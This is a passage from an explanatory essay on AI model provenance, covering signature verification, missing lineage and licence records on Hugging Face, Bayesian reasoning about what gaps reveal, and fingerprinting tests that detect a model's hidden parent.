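Contracts could also make it riskier to leave a parent out. Friedman and Leiserson point out that it is fairly easy to check whether a bill of materials exists and is well formed. If a buyer later finds that the product doesn't match it, the mismatch can be a breach of contract on its face. Calling the omission an oversight, as Cursor did, would then be a weak defense. If a breach cost four times what the supplier gained by leaving the parent out, doing so would pay only when the chance of discovery was below 20%, compared with 80%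 in the earlier example.

The buyer still has to discover the omission. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that when suppliers keep their inventories private, the scheme depends on the suppliers' own statements that the inventories exist and are good enough. They think laws against false claims, contract law and outside certification can reduce this problem if the requirements are clear. They also note that many of the largest model suppliers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the most widely used models may come with many known unknowns. The plan also needs a buyer with some bargaining power, which someone who downloads a free model doesn't have.

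### Whether anyone verifies the signatures

Integrity requires only that the publisher sign and the user check the signature. If a hub or a colleague loses the signature along the way, the user can get another copy from the publisher, since it is a separate file, but users often don't check it.

For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experienced security practitioners from 13 organisations about ordinary software. All of them signed their final products, but few verified signatures at earlier stages.

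| Practice | Practitioners, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Sign the final product | 18 |
| Verify source-code signatures before building the product | 4 |
| Verify signatures on third-party components | 3 |
| Verify the build's signature before deployment | 2 |

The three practitioners who verified third-party components treated the check as optional. Six practitioners named the lack of verification as a challenge. One said that if a colleague stopped signing code, "I don't think much would really happen." Another said they knew of no customers who verified the signatures on their products. Kalu and colleagues conclude that many organisations provide better evidence of origin for their own software than they require for the software they depend on.

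Many of these practitioners used other safeguards, such as scanning components for known flaws or rebuilding them from source, so they weren't necessarily careless. They also said that open-source components are rarely signed and that a stranger's signature doesn't establish trust. The sample is small. It consists mostly of people on security teams or at companies with security products, so ordinary developers probably verify even less often.

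Nguyen and colleagues found the same gap in code that loads AI models. They analysed 1,156 Python files that referred to models from their unsafe list, and none of the common patterns in the code included a signature or hash check. This is weaker evidence about developers in general, because people who use flagged models may be less careful than most. Some may also verify their downloads outside the analysed files.

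Software could check signatures for users. Google would like machine-learning frameworks to sign and verify models without extra work from developers. CoSAI wants model hubs to verify signatures too, but says users should still check for themselves, ideally just before loading the model. If a popular framework verified signatures by default, integrity checks would no longer depend on users remembering to run a command, though someone would still have to tell the framework which signer to expect.

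The interviews offer some support for Friedman and Leiserson's plan. Nine practitioners said that standards and regulations had influenced their organisations' adoption of other security measures, such as software bills of materials, but hadn't directly led them to adopt signing. One said their team had started collecting bills of materials more widely because of a US executive order. Official demand may therefore produce more records even if few people verify signatures.

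### Why lineage is harder to protect than integrity

For lineage, everyone between the original model and the user has to act. Suppose someone finds a backdoor in A's model, and a user is running a model three generations further on. To trace the backdoor to that user's model, an investigator needs each of the three publishers in the chain to have named its parent. If each does so with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance that the whole chain is intact is

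$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.343,$$

or about 34%. To raise it to 90%, each publisher would have to name its parent about 97% of the time.

Publishers' habits may not be independent. If careful publishers mostly build on one another's models, more chains will be complete than calculated here. But licence restrictions on Hugging Face disappear faster than a rate of 0.7 per step would imply.

The investigator also can't tell how many models a search for A's descendants missed, because a fine-tune whose publisher left out the parent looks the same as an unrelated model. Friedman and Leiserson's "known unknown" would help if publishers used it.

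Publishers in the middle of a chain have little reason to record which models they built on. If B names A's model as its source, the people who benefit most may be using a model that someone else built on B's, and B may never hear of them. A buyer can press its own supplier for records, but a supplier that started from a merged model it found on a hub has no contract with the person who made the merge.

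The distinction between integrity and lineage doesn't always help the user, because A's signature doesn't cover the quantized copies that people typically run at home. These users have to trace a copy's lineage just to check that it is A's model.

A stated lineage can also be false. Huynh and Hardouin explain in a later article, *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, why a user generally can't confirm a model's stated code and training data by repeating the training. Randomness in software and hardware changes the result, and the cost can be prohibitive (they give an estimate of $5 million for Llama 65B, a language model from Meta).

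### What the reply concedes

Defenders who make this reply give up the aim of holding unwilling parties to account. They can accept that voluntary records don't achieve this aim, and disagree only about whether that counts as a failure.

CoSAI sometimes claims that records do more than protect downstream users. It says that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the model and the one that issues signing keys. That is true of attackers who want A's valid signature on an altered file, but those willing to publish the file without A's signature don't have to compromise anyone.

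Losing A's name hurts only a republisher who wants to use that name. An impostor does, but Rakuten and Cursor already had well-known names of their own, and if they left out their parent models on purpose, they did so because they preferred not to be associated with them. Their customers are downstream users too, and a signature from either company wouldn't have told them which model it had built on. The reply therefore holds only for downstream users who want a particular publisher's files and those whose suppliers are willing or obliged to say what they built on.

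A provenance record offers even less protection to people who don't use the model. If B strips the record from A's model and a criminal then uses B's copy for fraud, the victims never downloaded the model, so they had no signature to check. The police may want to know who released the copy and what it was made from, but on this view, records aren't meant to provide that information.

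## How much a missing record tells a user today

Critics and defenders of voluntary records first disagree about what a user can conclude from a missing record. If unraveling worked, honest publishers would fill in their records, and a missing record would identify a publisher with something to hide. But if many honest publishers also omit records, a user can conclude very little from a missing one. The answer depends on how often publishers who are hiding something omit a record and how often everyone else does. Several teams have measured omission across all publishers, but nobody has measured it for only those hiding something, because they don't identify themselves.

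### How many models have a record

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 29.6% of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 had a base-model tag and 7.1% named a training dataset.

Some of the other 70.4% may have been trained from scratch, in which case they have no parent and their publishers were right to leave the tag blank. Ajibode's snapshot from January 2025, for example, includes 48,168 reinforcement-learning models, such as small programs that learn to play a game, and people often train these from scratch. Nobody knows how many of the hub's models are derivatives, so the number of derivatives without a tag is also unknown. If 35% of all models were derivatives, about 85% of those would have a tag, but if 60% were, only about half would.

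Some publishers also name the parent outside the tag, in the model card or repository name. Xu and colleagues' map, which drew on these sources as well as tags, has about one link to a parent for every two models. A merged model can account for several links, but the ratio is still high enough to suggest that many models with a blank tag have a parent named in the text.

Other models have no text at all. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, 67% of which had a model card. A model with no card normally has no base-model tag either. If a similar share of models lacked cards in Jewitt and colleagues' snapshot, nearly half of the untagged models had no card. Laufer and colleagues also report that missing cards are far more common among models with no known relatives, but this is partly circular because they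 identified relatives from the metadata.

Popular models have better records. Erfan and colleagues generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and 39.4% of those AIBOMs named a dataset, over five times the share for the whole hub.

| Record | Models counted | Share with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | All of Hugging Face, 1.86 million | 67.0% |
| Base-model tag | All of Hugging Face, 1.92 million | 29.6% |
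| Training dataset | All of Hugging Face, 1.92 million | 7.1% |
| Training dataset | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | 39.4% |
| Licence | The same 97,940 | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | The same 97,940 | 58.7% |
| Training settings | The same 97,940 | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | The same 97,940 | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | The same 97,940 | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | The same 97,940 | 9.8% |

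Some of the gaps in these AIBOMs probably come from the software that generated them. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and evaluation metrics, were empty in all 97,940 files. Many model cards on Hugging Face give benchmark scores, so the generator must have missed them. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 were more than a placeholder. The fields the format requires, such as a serial number, were complete in every file, presumably because the generator fills them in itself. Erfan and colleagues warn developers not to take the existence of an AIBOM as evidence that it is complete. Their list of fields also omits the parent model, so a high score wouldn't show that the publisher had named it.

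### Ordinary reasons for a gap

Documentation gets shorter as people build on each other's models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derivative models' cards contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Omissions from such a card may depend more on the publisher's software than on the publisher's decisions.

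File formats also cause gaps. GGUF has no field for the build environment, which helps explain why Liu and Tsai never found it recorded. In 19 of their 198 repositories, the model card did state which release of the conversion software the publisher used. Two publishers who use a standard template wrote 18 of those cards.

In one of Liu and Tsai's checks, a deliberate omission can look the same as an innocent one. Some publishers calibrate a quantized model on sample text, and the conversion software records this in the file unless the publisher turns this off. If the record is missing, a reader can't tell whether the publisher hid the calibration or never did any, so Liu and Tsai had to assume there was none.

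Many models with missing records are probably abandoned experiments. In Ajibode's snapshot, 50.8% of models had no label for the task they perform. These averaged 168 downloads, compared with 2,168 for labelled models. Even a widely downloaded model can lack records for an ordinary reason. Ajibode gives the example of `peft-internal-testing/opt-125m`, which has neither a licence nor a stated method of derivation. Its name suggests that somebody uploaded it to test software.

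Ajibode also comes closest to testing whether missing records hide worse problems than the visible ones show. Among 317,133 language models, more than half of the fields for licence and method of derivation were empty. Ajibode trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, then looked for chains of models with conflicting licences, such as a non-commercial model with a commercial derivative. The share of distinct licence sequences containing a conflict rose from 34.8% before the gaps were filled to 36.8% afterwards.

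The result is weak evidence that most gaps are innocent, because a larger rise might be expected if publishers left licences blank mainly to hide conflicts. But the program was trained on records from publishers who had filled in the fields, so its predictions would miss any difference in how publishers who leave blanks behave. The percentages also count each sequence once, however many models share it. The result is not evidence about hidden parents, because Ajibode filled in licences and methods along links that were already known.

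### Licences that disappear between dataset and application

Developers may have a motive to drop a licence restriction, so licence restrictions offer another way to look for concealment. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. It took the links between datasets and models from Hugging Face metadata, then searched GitHub for code that loads the models. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

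The team measured how often licences survived in the remaining 87,639 chains, where all three had a recognised licence. Permissive licences such as MIT survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Of the 15,678 chains that began with a share-alike licence, which requires derivatives to keep the same terms, only 739 (4.7%) still had one at the end.

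A developer who never looked at the dataset's licence and released everything under MIT would preserve every permissive licence and lose all the others, so the 95.1% figure doesn't show that developers take care to preserve permissive licences. Jewitt and colleagues suggest instead that developers choose a permissive licence, or none, when they can't satisfy the original terms. Both kinds of developer produce the same chain. Since well over nine in ten restrictions vanish, as they also do over a few generations in Xu and colleagues' map, a user can't tell from a missing restriction whether a developer removed it on purpose.

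In their *Permissive-Washing* audit, Jewitt and colleagues found the full licence text for only 4.2% of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, and both the text and a copyright notice for 3.2%. They also checked 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations and found both for seven. If Rakuten did leave out DeepSeek's MIT licence, the omission alone would not have been unusual on Hugging Face.

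Missing licence text would have stood out more on GitHub, where 91.9% of the permissively licensed applications in the same audit included it. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how GitHub and Hugging Face are designed. GitHub is organised around files, and a licence file is a standard part of a project. Hugging Face encourages publishers to choose a licence in the model card's metadata, and many never add the file.

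All the chains in the licence study begin with a model whose publisher named a training dataset, which only 7.1% do. The researchers don't claim to know whether those publishers are more or less careful than the rest.

*Don't Trust the Label* advises developers to treat undeclared training data as a risk signal. This makes sense for legal risk, because a developer can't check the rights to an unnamed dataset, whatever the reason for the omission. But a missing declaration would be nearly useless as a sign of concealment, because it would cast suspicion on about 93% of the models on Hugging Face.

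### How many models are signed

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many models on public hubs carry an OpenSSF signature. The nearest figure is for an older method, in which a publisher on Hugging Face can use a personal key to sign each change to a model's repository, called a commit. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined models with at least five commits. In 2023 these models received 2.02 million commits, of which publishers signed about 1,240, or six in every 10,000. Hugging Face marked only 296 of the signatures as valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed, because the site doesn't publish its users' keys. These figures predate version 1.0 of OpenSSF's signing tool, so signing may be more common now.

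Signing is more common in software generally, although the comparison is a distant one. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, searched 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59%. But when somebody edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit by default with its own key. About half of the 62.6 million commit authors had commits signed only by a platform in this way, without setting up a key themselves, and only 0.74% had a personal key.

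### What a gap should do to a user's suspicions

Suppose a fraction $p$ of publishers are hiding something. Let $h$ be the share of them who omit a record, and $q$ the share of everyone else who omit it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a publisher with a missing record is hiding something is

$$P(\text{hiding} \mid \text{missing}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,q}.$$

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 publishers (2%) are hiding something and always omit the record. If 70% of the other 980 also omit it, 706 records are missing, and a missing record raises the probability that a publisher is hiding something from 2% to only 2.8%. If just 5% of the others omit it, 69 records are missing and the probability rises to 29%.

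| Other publishers who omit the record | Suspicion if all hiders omit it | Suspicion if half of the hiders omit it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 9.3% |
| 5% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| 2% | 50.5% | 33.8% |

The last column matters because hiders can enter a false record instead of omitting one. If half of them do this and 70% of honest publishers omit the record, a publisher with no record is slightly less likely than average to be a hider (1.4% instead of 2%).

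The 70% in the example happens to be close to the share of Hugging Face models without a base-model tag. That share includes original models, so it isn't an estimate of $q$ for derivatives. Still, a user who sees a blank tag and knows nothing else about the model is probably near the top of the table.

Several missing records tell a user less than they would if records went missing independently, because gaps tend to come together. Erfan and colleagues found that 65% of the models with a link to a research paper also named a dataset, compared with 35% of those without one. Suppose a user starts with a 2% suspicion that a publisher is hiding something, and a missing record doubles the odds. Three independent gaps would raise that suspicion to 14%. In the extreme case, where the same careless publishers leave out all three records, the first gap raises it to 3.9% and the other two add nothing.

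### Whether a record that is present reassures

Even when a record is present, it can be wrong. *Don't Trust the Label*, by Jewitt and colleagues, describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. The dataset circulated under an MIT license label, although the books' rights holders had never given permission.

Another danger is that the people who most need to look trustworthy will be the keenest to get a mark of trust. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this using TRUSTe, a company that let websites display its privacy seal if they met its rules and paid a fee. He compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million other popular sites, judging both groups by data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, gave a fresh email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that came back. It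 also installed downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy after Edelman controlled for popularity and top-level domain. The gap was smaller but remained when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

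Edelman shows that a seal should increase a user's trust only if

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy}),$$

so trustworthy sites must have the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, and Edelman blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves, and it had revoked two certifications in ten years. A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, had three untrustworthy sites among 287, or about 1%. Edelman takes this as evidence that checking applicants properly helps, but three sites are too few to support much. In the comparison limited to sites with downloads or forms, his estimate for BBBOnLine was negative too, though not statistically significant.

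In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as a yardstick, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as untrustworthy. Of four sites Edelman had singled out, TRUSTe said that two had left its programme, one had appeared on its list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new certification.

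TRUSTe's objection to the study's yardstick is fair. Edelman himself says a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the study doesn't show that TRUSTe failed to enforce its own standards. But people who saw the seal probably took it as a sign that the site was safe to use, and sites with the seal were slightly less likely to be safe than sites without it.

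A model signature gives a user much less assurance than a TRUSTe seal did. TRUSTe said that it had looked at how a site handled personal data. A signature certifies only an identity, not anyone's opinion of the publisher, and sometimes it barely does that, because a publisher can sign with a bare key (OpenSSF, 2025). An attacker can also make a key for free, while an untrustworthy site at least had to apply to TRUSTe and pay.

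On the other hand, other people's signatures can't devalue a good publisher's, whereas every bad site with TRUSTe's seal made the seal worth less to honest members. Even if a thousand strangers sign malicious models, NVIDIA's signature still shows that NVIDIA released the file, and users can rely on what they already know about NVIDIA.

This advantage disappears if users look only for the word "Signed". Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 1% of publishers are malicious, and that half of them sign their models to look respectable, while only 10% of the others sign theirs. A model with a valid signature from a stranger would have a 4.8% chance of being malicious, nearly five times the average. There is no evidence that this has happened on model hubs. Mockus found that authors who sign commits are less likely than others to have garbled or machine-made names, but having an ordinary name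 doesn't prove that someone is honest.

The reputation of signatures could also change. None of the 61 sites with TRUSTe's seal in July 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with the seal were. (This is lower than 5.4%, presumably because it includes sites outside the list of popular ones.) Edelman had no record of the sites' earlier behavior, so he assumed it was the same as when he studied them. He attributes the increase to less reputable sites joining to benefit from the good name that early members had given the seal. The best-known signers of models today are companies such as NVIDIA and IBM. Users who learn from them that signed models are safe could be easy to fool later.

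### What would make a gap informative

If 2% of publishers are hiding something and always omit the record, a missing record means a 10% chance of concealment once about 82% of honest publishers keep theirs. For that chance to reach 50%, about 98% of honest publishers would have to keep the record, or about 89% if 10% of publishers were hiding something.

Voluntary signing rates have been far below these levels. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* compares Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software. Maven Central, which hosts Java packages, has required signatures since 2005, and 97.1% of its files from 2023 were signed. The rate was 1.0% on Docker Hub and 0.2% on PyPI, where signing was optional. PyPI stopped accepting this kind of signature partway through 2023.

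Judging by Docker Hub's figure, good tools aren't enough to make signing common. Its standard software has a signing command, and every signature the researchers found there was valid, but hardly anyone signed. Signing increased after Docker Hub made information about an image's origin more visible in 2019, but it remained rare. The SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing at any of the sites.

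At Maven Central's signing rate, a missing signature would raise a user's suspicion from 2% to about 41%, if the hiders still omitted signatures. Some missing signatures there are innocent, because the site doesn't require them for packages it takes from other registries. A failed signature check would be much weaker evidence than a missing signature. Only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures from 2023 were valid, and nearly all the failures involved problems with the key, such as expiry.

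A default could have much the same effect as a rule, as it did when GitHub signed commits with its own key. Automatic signing at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype that OpenSSF describes, would make unsigned models unusual, but the signature wouldn't name a parent model. A blank base-model tag would be informative only if upload software filled in the parent for derivatives and entered "none" for original models, because otherwise a blank could still be correct for an original model.

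Some missing records are already informative because a user can compare a model with a narrower group than the whole hub. NVIDIA signs everything in its own catalogue, so a missing signature there would mean something had gone wrong, though a user would have to notice it. Similarly, a missing software version means little on most quantized models, but it would be odd on one from either of the two publishers whose template includes it.

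All of these estimates assume that hiders keep leaving gaps after gaps become suspicious. A hider who notices can enter a false parent instead. If only 5% of hiders still left the field blank, the same rate as honest publishers, the user would learn nothing from a gap and suspicion would stay at 2%. By then, wider adoption would have caught the hiders who were slow to adapt, but somebody would have to compare the stated parent with the model's weights to catch the others.

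## Whether a hidden parent model can be found without its publisher's help

Catching a publisher who names a false parent requires examining the model itself. Critics and defenders of voluntary records also disagree about how well that works. If a test can prove that B's model descends from A's, B gains little by deleting A's records, because the chance of discovery, $d$, no longer depends on what B writes down.

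Readers recognised Rakuten's and Cursor's parent models from labels that a more careful publisher would have changed. A model fingerprint is a property of the weights or outputs that can show descent without any label. Researchers have developed three main kinds of fingerprint test, which differ in the access they require.

| Test | Needed from the suspect model | Needed from the possible parent |
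|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Its weights | Its weights |
| Comparing outputs | Its answers to prompts | Its answers to the same prompts, and usually those of some unrelated models |
| Matching the training order | The probabilities it gives to chosen texts, or an estimate of them | Its training data, in the order it was used |

### Comparing the weights

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two developers who follow the same recipe on the same data still end up with different weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's finished weights, and much of their pattern survives.

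Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. The basic version requires both sets of weights and two models with the same architecture. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of numbers in a weight matrix. The test goes like this:

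1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to every unit in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units that gives the greatest total similarity.
3. Check whether the pairing matches units in the same position, the first with the first and so on. For a fine-tune it mostly will. For unrelated models the pairing is random.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

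For a layer with $h$ units, where unit $i$ of one model is paired with unit $\pi(i)$ of the other, the third step uses the rank correlation

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

This is 1 if every unit is paired with its counterpart, and close to 0 if the pairing is random.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test detected all of them. In the examples they list, the p-values for related models were too small for the computer to represent, below about $10^{-307}$. One of the related models, Llemma, had been further trained on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), over a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

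To check whether very similar training alone could make two models look related, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The test found no sign of a relationship at any of four points in training.

The tester can choose the false-positive rate, so a cut-off of one in a million will wrongly flag one in a million unrelated pairs. The proof requires only one of the two models to have been trained in the ordinary way, so publisher A can test its own model against B's without trusting anything B says.

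But B can make the basic test miss a real relationship by disguising the weights after training. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a second version that compares how the units of both models respond to the same inputs, and it also works on models with different architectures. It has no proven error rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values, and its results for every related pair were close to zero. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had supplied the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

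A match between models A and B shows that they share an origin, but not which came first. Both could be fine-tunes of a third model. Release dates will often settle the order, but not if B's developer trained it from A's weights before A's publisher released them.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA for routine use on Hugging Face. It downloads 100–300 MB of samples from a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of the full 15 GB or so, and compares them with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. They tested it on 15 models whose publishers had documented their parentage, comparing each with eight possible parents. It found all 13 true pairs and flagged none of the 107 unrelated ones. That is encouraging, but if those pairs were independent, a tool that wrongly flags nearly 3% of unrelated pairs could still flag none of the 107.

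The tool also reads GGUF files. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. So a user can check a quantized copy's stated parent even when the model card omits the settings that Liu and Tsai needed to reproduce such a copy exactly.

modelDNA can also estimate the proportions of a merge. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so the merged model's samples are roughly the same average of the parents' samples, and the tool solves for the proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. Someone who merges three models and lists only two could therefore get caught, provided the tester thinks of trying the third.

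Two more recent papers use singular values, which describe how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. *Who Built This Model?* (August 2026) uses them to trace lineage and notes that some earlier methods could only check one suspect against one designated source. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026) takes its fingerprint from the stored weights alone, so the tester doesn't have to run the model.

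### Comparing outputs with a baseline of unrelated models

None of this works on a model like Composer 2, which outsiders can only query.

A fine-tuned model's answers tend to resemble its parent's, but so do those of unrelated models trained on similar text. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two separately trained models did. A tester therefore needs to know how much agreement to expect between unrelated models.

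Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, estimate this from control models, which are models known not to be the suspect's parent. Their procedure needs only the ability to query each model:

1. Send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and the controls. Leave out prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
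2. Record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. Test whether the first rate is higher than every one of the others, with a correction for running several tests at once.

For $T$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the agreement between the possible parent $f$ and the suspect $g$ is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j)=g(x_j)],$$

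the share of prompts on which both give the same first token. If $\mu_i$ is the suspect's agreement with control $i$, the null hypothesis for that control is $\mu \le \mu_i$. The tester declares a parent only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control, with a combined significance level of 5%.

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on two sets of models from Hugging Face, over 600 in all, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real derivatives (its recall). They later got similar results with 500 prompts by choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed.

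Precision was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts but fell with more, because the test began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models. Precision also depends heavily on the controls. With only four controls chosen at random, it fell to 55% on the set of larger, general-purpose models and was below 10% on the other set, which included specialised medical and coding models.

The test is more reliable when the tester already suspects a particular parent. In that case, precision was close to 100%, because an error counts only if it points to that parent. This would help someone checking a rumour about Composer 2 and Kimi, but not someone searching for the unknown parent of a random upload.

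*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a way to check whether a reseller service, which offers many companies' models through one interface, is running the model it advertises. Bruckner asked 165 models on one such service for things like a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. Models are bad at being random, and each skews towards different answers, so comparing the answers can help tell models apart. The check had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that a threshold which wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models would also wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. One flagship model sold under a proprietary brand was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model.

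The habits are much less informative about ancestry. They identified a model's family correctly 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

### Stemma and shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) proposed an output test that uses multiple-choice questions. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copy descends from which.

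Stemma relies on a similar idea. It looks for shared wrong answers, which can reveal a link between two models. Shared right answers are weak evidence because many models know them. From 3,000 exam questions, Stemma selects 40 that the possible parent gets wrong. For each question, the parent must pick the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must seldom pick it. The tester then asks the suspect model the 40 questions, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often it makes the parent's mistakes.

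In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, an unrelated model from the same company, did so for 10.

To use Stemma, a tester needs the parent's token probabilities to choose the questions, but only text from the suspect. The method tests for shared lineage in general, so a suspect that tests positive could be the parent's descendant, ancestor or sibling. Zhang and colleagues formed 770 pairs from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and 98 of the pairs were related. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. In a separate trial on 1,260 pairs, where the suspects ran with different system prompts, retrieval tools and sampling settings, it detected 93.5%.

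On the main set of pairs, the test by Nikolić and colleagues detected only 19.4% at the same false-positive rate. Most of the gap seems to come from how the prompts were formatted. Prompts for many suspect models were wrapped in a chat template, while those for the pre-trained parents were plain text, and changing the format can easily change the first token of an answer. When all the prompts were plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. But an outsider can't choose the format when testing a commercial chatbot, which is the most important use, so Stemma's advantage there is real.

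The 1% is less certain than it looks, because the threshold depends on the six or seven highest scores among 672 unrelated pairs. A different sample of models could easily have moved the threshold.

### Matching the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model retains text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and that a fine-tune inherits this pattern from its parent. Their paper, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, takes its name from the palimpsest, a parchment that has been scraped clean and written on again, with traces of the older text still visible.

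Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random. An unrelated model may have learned from exactly the same documents, but it has no reason to favour those that happened to come late in A's run. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of A's training run, and A can test it as follows:

1. Take a random sample of texts from the training data and note when each was used.
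2. Find out how probable the suspect considers each text.
3. Subtract the result for an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these differences and the training order.

In symbols, the statistic is

$$\rho\big(\log p_B(x_i) - \log p_0(x_i),\; t_i\big),$$

where $p_B(x_i)$ is the probability that B's model gives to text $x_i$, $p_0(x_i)$ is the reference model's, and $t_i$ is the text's place in the training order. The correlation is tiny even for A's own model, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. But because the shuffle was random, A can calculate the exact chance of getting such a correlation by luck.

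Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers have published the training data and its order. They used 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Three of the six were small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that obscured their parent had also damaged them.

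The test also found a mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used model. The model is documented as having been trained on a version of the dataset with duplicates removed, but what it memorized matches the training order of the version with duplicates ($p = 10^{-60}$), presumably because somebody mixed up two files.

If the suspect model's owner gives out only its answers, A can estimate the probabilities from those. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone, without any access to the model, as someone who has received fraudulent messages would have to. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but A would have to retrain part of its own model several times, and in trials with very small models, modest fine-tuning by B weakened the result.

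The main obstacle is that hardly anyone outside the company knows the order of the training data. A developer can run the test privately, but if it accuses somebody, the public has to take its word for the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, but most publishers on Hugging Face haven't even named a dataset.

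### Why an accurate test can make mostly false accusations

If a hub tests 10,000 models with no stated parent and 100 of them are hidden derivatives, a test with 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will find 85 of the 100. It will also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the 184 flagged models will be false positives.

As with missing records, the cause is that innocent publishers greatly outnumber those hiding something. A lower false-positive rate makes an enormous difference:

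| False-positive rate | Hidden derivatives found | Innocent models flagged | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 85 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 85 | 1 | 99% |

This is also why the precision Nikolić and colleagues report wouldn't hold in a scan of a whole hub. In their larger set, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, so relatively few models could be flagged by mistake.

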